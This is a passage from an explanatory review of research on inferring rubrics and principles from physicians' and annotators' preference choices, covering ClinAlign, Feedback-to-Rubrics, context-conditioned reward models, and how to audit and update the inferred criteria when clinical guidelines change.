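The effect of the extra questions is harder to interpret. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computing, scores rose steadily as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, which suggests that variety helps more than repetition. But the main runs typically stopped improving within 20 steps. If the reported batch size of 64 means 64 questions, they had used at most about 1,280 questions by then, far fewer than were available even before the extra ones were added. The extra questions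 also came from different sources, which could explain some of the gain.

Reasoning scores rose by 0 to 6.9 points. Lyu and colleagues consider these gains small and inconsistent, and conclude that training on rubrics mainly makes answers more helpful and safer. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard, above OpenAI's o3 (31.6) but below Baichuan-M2 (34.7), a medical model of similar size.

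The principles can also be used without training. In Lyu and colleagues' self-revision tool, a model classifies the question, looks up the matching principles, writes a rubric from them and revises its draft answer. This raised HealthBench Hard scores for all the models they tested, though the benefit levelled off after a few revisions.

None of the models in the main results learned from the preference pairs alone. Lyu and colleagues could have run DPO on the physicians' 7,034 majority choices. Without that comparison, their results do not show that criteria work better than preferences. Like *Towards Spec Learning*, the study also lacks a control in which the model writes criteria without seeing which answers won.

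### Criteria from comments in the margin

A written comment leaves less to infer about a reviewer's criteria than a choice between answers does. For example, a physician reviewing a model's answer might highlight "this is often a strained muscle" and write "too reassuring before anyone has examined the patient".

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) infers general rules from collections of such comments. A language model drafts a rubric in which each criterion includes when it applies, what to say, how it differs from similar criteria, and examples. Another model call uses the rubric to predict the expert's comment on a highlighted passage, and a judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. The method then revises the criteria that led to poor predictions. After ten rounds of this, it keeps the rubric that best predicts a separate set of comments.

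| Average score for predicted comments | No rubric | Three similar past comments | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Student essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical conversations | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| All nine tasks | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Only the proposals and essays had naturally occurring comments, and the gains on both were modest. On proposals, the improvement was within the variation between runs. For the other seven tasks, a language model had written the comments from existing rubrics. The medical comments, for example, came from HealthBench criteria that an answer had failed. On those tasks, the method was therefore recovering criteria that someone had already written down, which is easier than recovering tacit ones.

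In six of the tasks, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the inferred rubric with the original. On a 10-point scale, refinement raised coverage of the original criteria by 1.17 points on average and lowered precision by 0.19, so the rubrics gained relevant criteria along with a few unnecessary ones. When models revised poor drafts, the revisions met 4.30 more of the original criteria with the refined rubric and 3.41 more without a rubric.

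The method always receives the highlighted passage, so the tests don't show whether a rubric would help a model detect that "this is often a strained muscle" needs a comment.

### Stating the context before choosing

Annotators sometimes disagree about a pair of answers because they imagine different situations. Answer A suits the patient with chest tightness, but a cardiologist preparing a leaflet on its causes might prefer answer B. Pitis and colleagues therefore propose stating the context or criterion before asking which answer is better.

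They show that a reward model's error on a pair cannot exceed the sum of two parts:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ is the true difference in value between the two answers, *c* is the true context, and a hat marks the model's estimate of either. The first part is the error the model would make if it knew the context, and the second is the change in its estimate from guessing the wrong context. If a clinic states that the user is a patient, the second part disappears.

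Evidence from physicians partly supports this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that missing or ambiguous information in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

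A model also has to use the context it receives. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers in which the better one depends entirely on the stated criterion. For an essay defending pineapple on pizza, one criterion favours the answer with nutritional facts and another favours the answer about the effect on the food industry. Models did no better than guessing without the criterion, but GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when given it, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on similar pairs reached 98.5%.

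The same models often failed to apply a criterion that conflicted with their usual judgments. When told to prefer bad answers, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the answer people had originally preferred in 39% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and the trained reward model did so in 52%. These models date from 2024, but a clinic should still test whether its judge chooses differently when a criterion changes.

A model can also infer contexts from choices. GPT-4 Turbo played five users with different written profiles, then tried to reconstruct each profile from some of that user's choices. The reward model predicted 53% of the users' other choices without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. Real physicians' standards may be harder to reconstruct, since they did not begin as a written paragraph.

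### Are these the experts' reasons?

Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with people's choices, and that several different lists may explain the same choices equally well. In some runs, their method produced a principle favoring verbose or redundant answers. The annotators probably did not follow such a rule consciously, but they tended to choose longer answers.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared features recovered from feedback with the reasons people gave for their choices. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model name each feature, such as "uses emojis". They then took 5,000 choices that annotators had explained in writing and compared the features with those explanations, which the method had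 not seen. A judge found that at least one of the roughly four features on which the answers differed matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features on which the answers did not differ.

The recovered features are therefore somewhat related to people's stated reasons, but four in ten explanations matched none of the features. The test is also generous, because a match shows only that the method detected the difference the annotator mentioned, not that it identified that difference as the reason for the choice. The explanations are an imperfect standard too, because people are often bad at explaining their choices.

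ClinAlign relies on physicians to correct the model's guesses, but people can prefer a corrected explanation even when it predicts their choices no better. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had participants make 20 choices, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw three inferred preferences and could keep or remove each one. These corrections raised prediction accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas but did not improve it for films (−0.7 points). Participants still clearly preferred the summary of their film tastes that used their corrections. Letting them adjust each inferred preference on a five-level scale raised accuracy for films by 2.6 points. A physician's approval of a rubric is similarly weak evidence that it describes how she chose.

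Some choices may have no underlying reason to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference, and suggests checking whether each person's attitude is consistent. Some of the two-to-one splits in ClinAlign may have been close to random, but GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric to explain the majority's choice every time. A hospital could show physicians some pairs again after a few weeks and infer criteria only from the choices they repeat.

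It could also record reasons when the choice is made. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators explained each choice in one to three sentences, and the researchers used these explanations only for auditing. Such notes are self-reports. An experiment that changes only the feature in question and has physicians choose again gives stronger evidence. If they still prefer answer A after someone has padded it to the length of answer B, brevity did not decide their choice. Yang and colleagues tested lawyers' preference for length in a similar way.

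A principle inferred from preference pairs can be worth finding even if no one used it as a reason for their choices, because a model trained on the pairs may still learn it. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against answers that refused a request, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples raised a reward model's safety score by 37% without lowering its overall performance. Developers could make this correction without knowing why each user had voted that way.

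### Who checks, and what happens when guidelines change?

The physicians who made the choices can best judge whether a principle resembles their reasons. But a principle can describe their choices accurately and still recommend something outdated or unsafe, so a physician who did not take part should check it against the current guideline. In ClinAlign, a second physician audited each corrected rubric, but GPT-5.1 generated the rubrics for the 16,872 extra questions, and these did not go through the same correction process. A hospital using this approach would need to check a sample of those rubrics as well as the 119 principles.

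*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites Mutisya and colleagues' argument that relying on expert opinion rather than guidelines with tracked versions may increase disagreement between graders. Tracked versions also help when the guidance changes. Suppose a new guideline requires assessment of exertional chest tightness within one day instead of two. If the old limit is in a written principle, the hospital can find it, edit it and generate new rubrics. A model trained on the old rubrics would need retraining.

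General principles may not contain the limit. If a principle only requires the answer to state when to seek care, GPT-5.1 supplies the number of days when it writes the rubric for a question, and it may supply the old number. The hospital would have to give GPT-5.1 the new guideline and check the rubrics it writes.

The original choices are harder to update, because the label "A" doesn't record which guideline the physician had in mind. Repeating the inference on old pairs could bring back the two-day rule. The hospital should date every choice and have physicians relabel the pairs that the new guideline affects before inferring the principles again.
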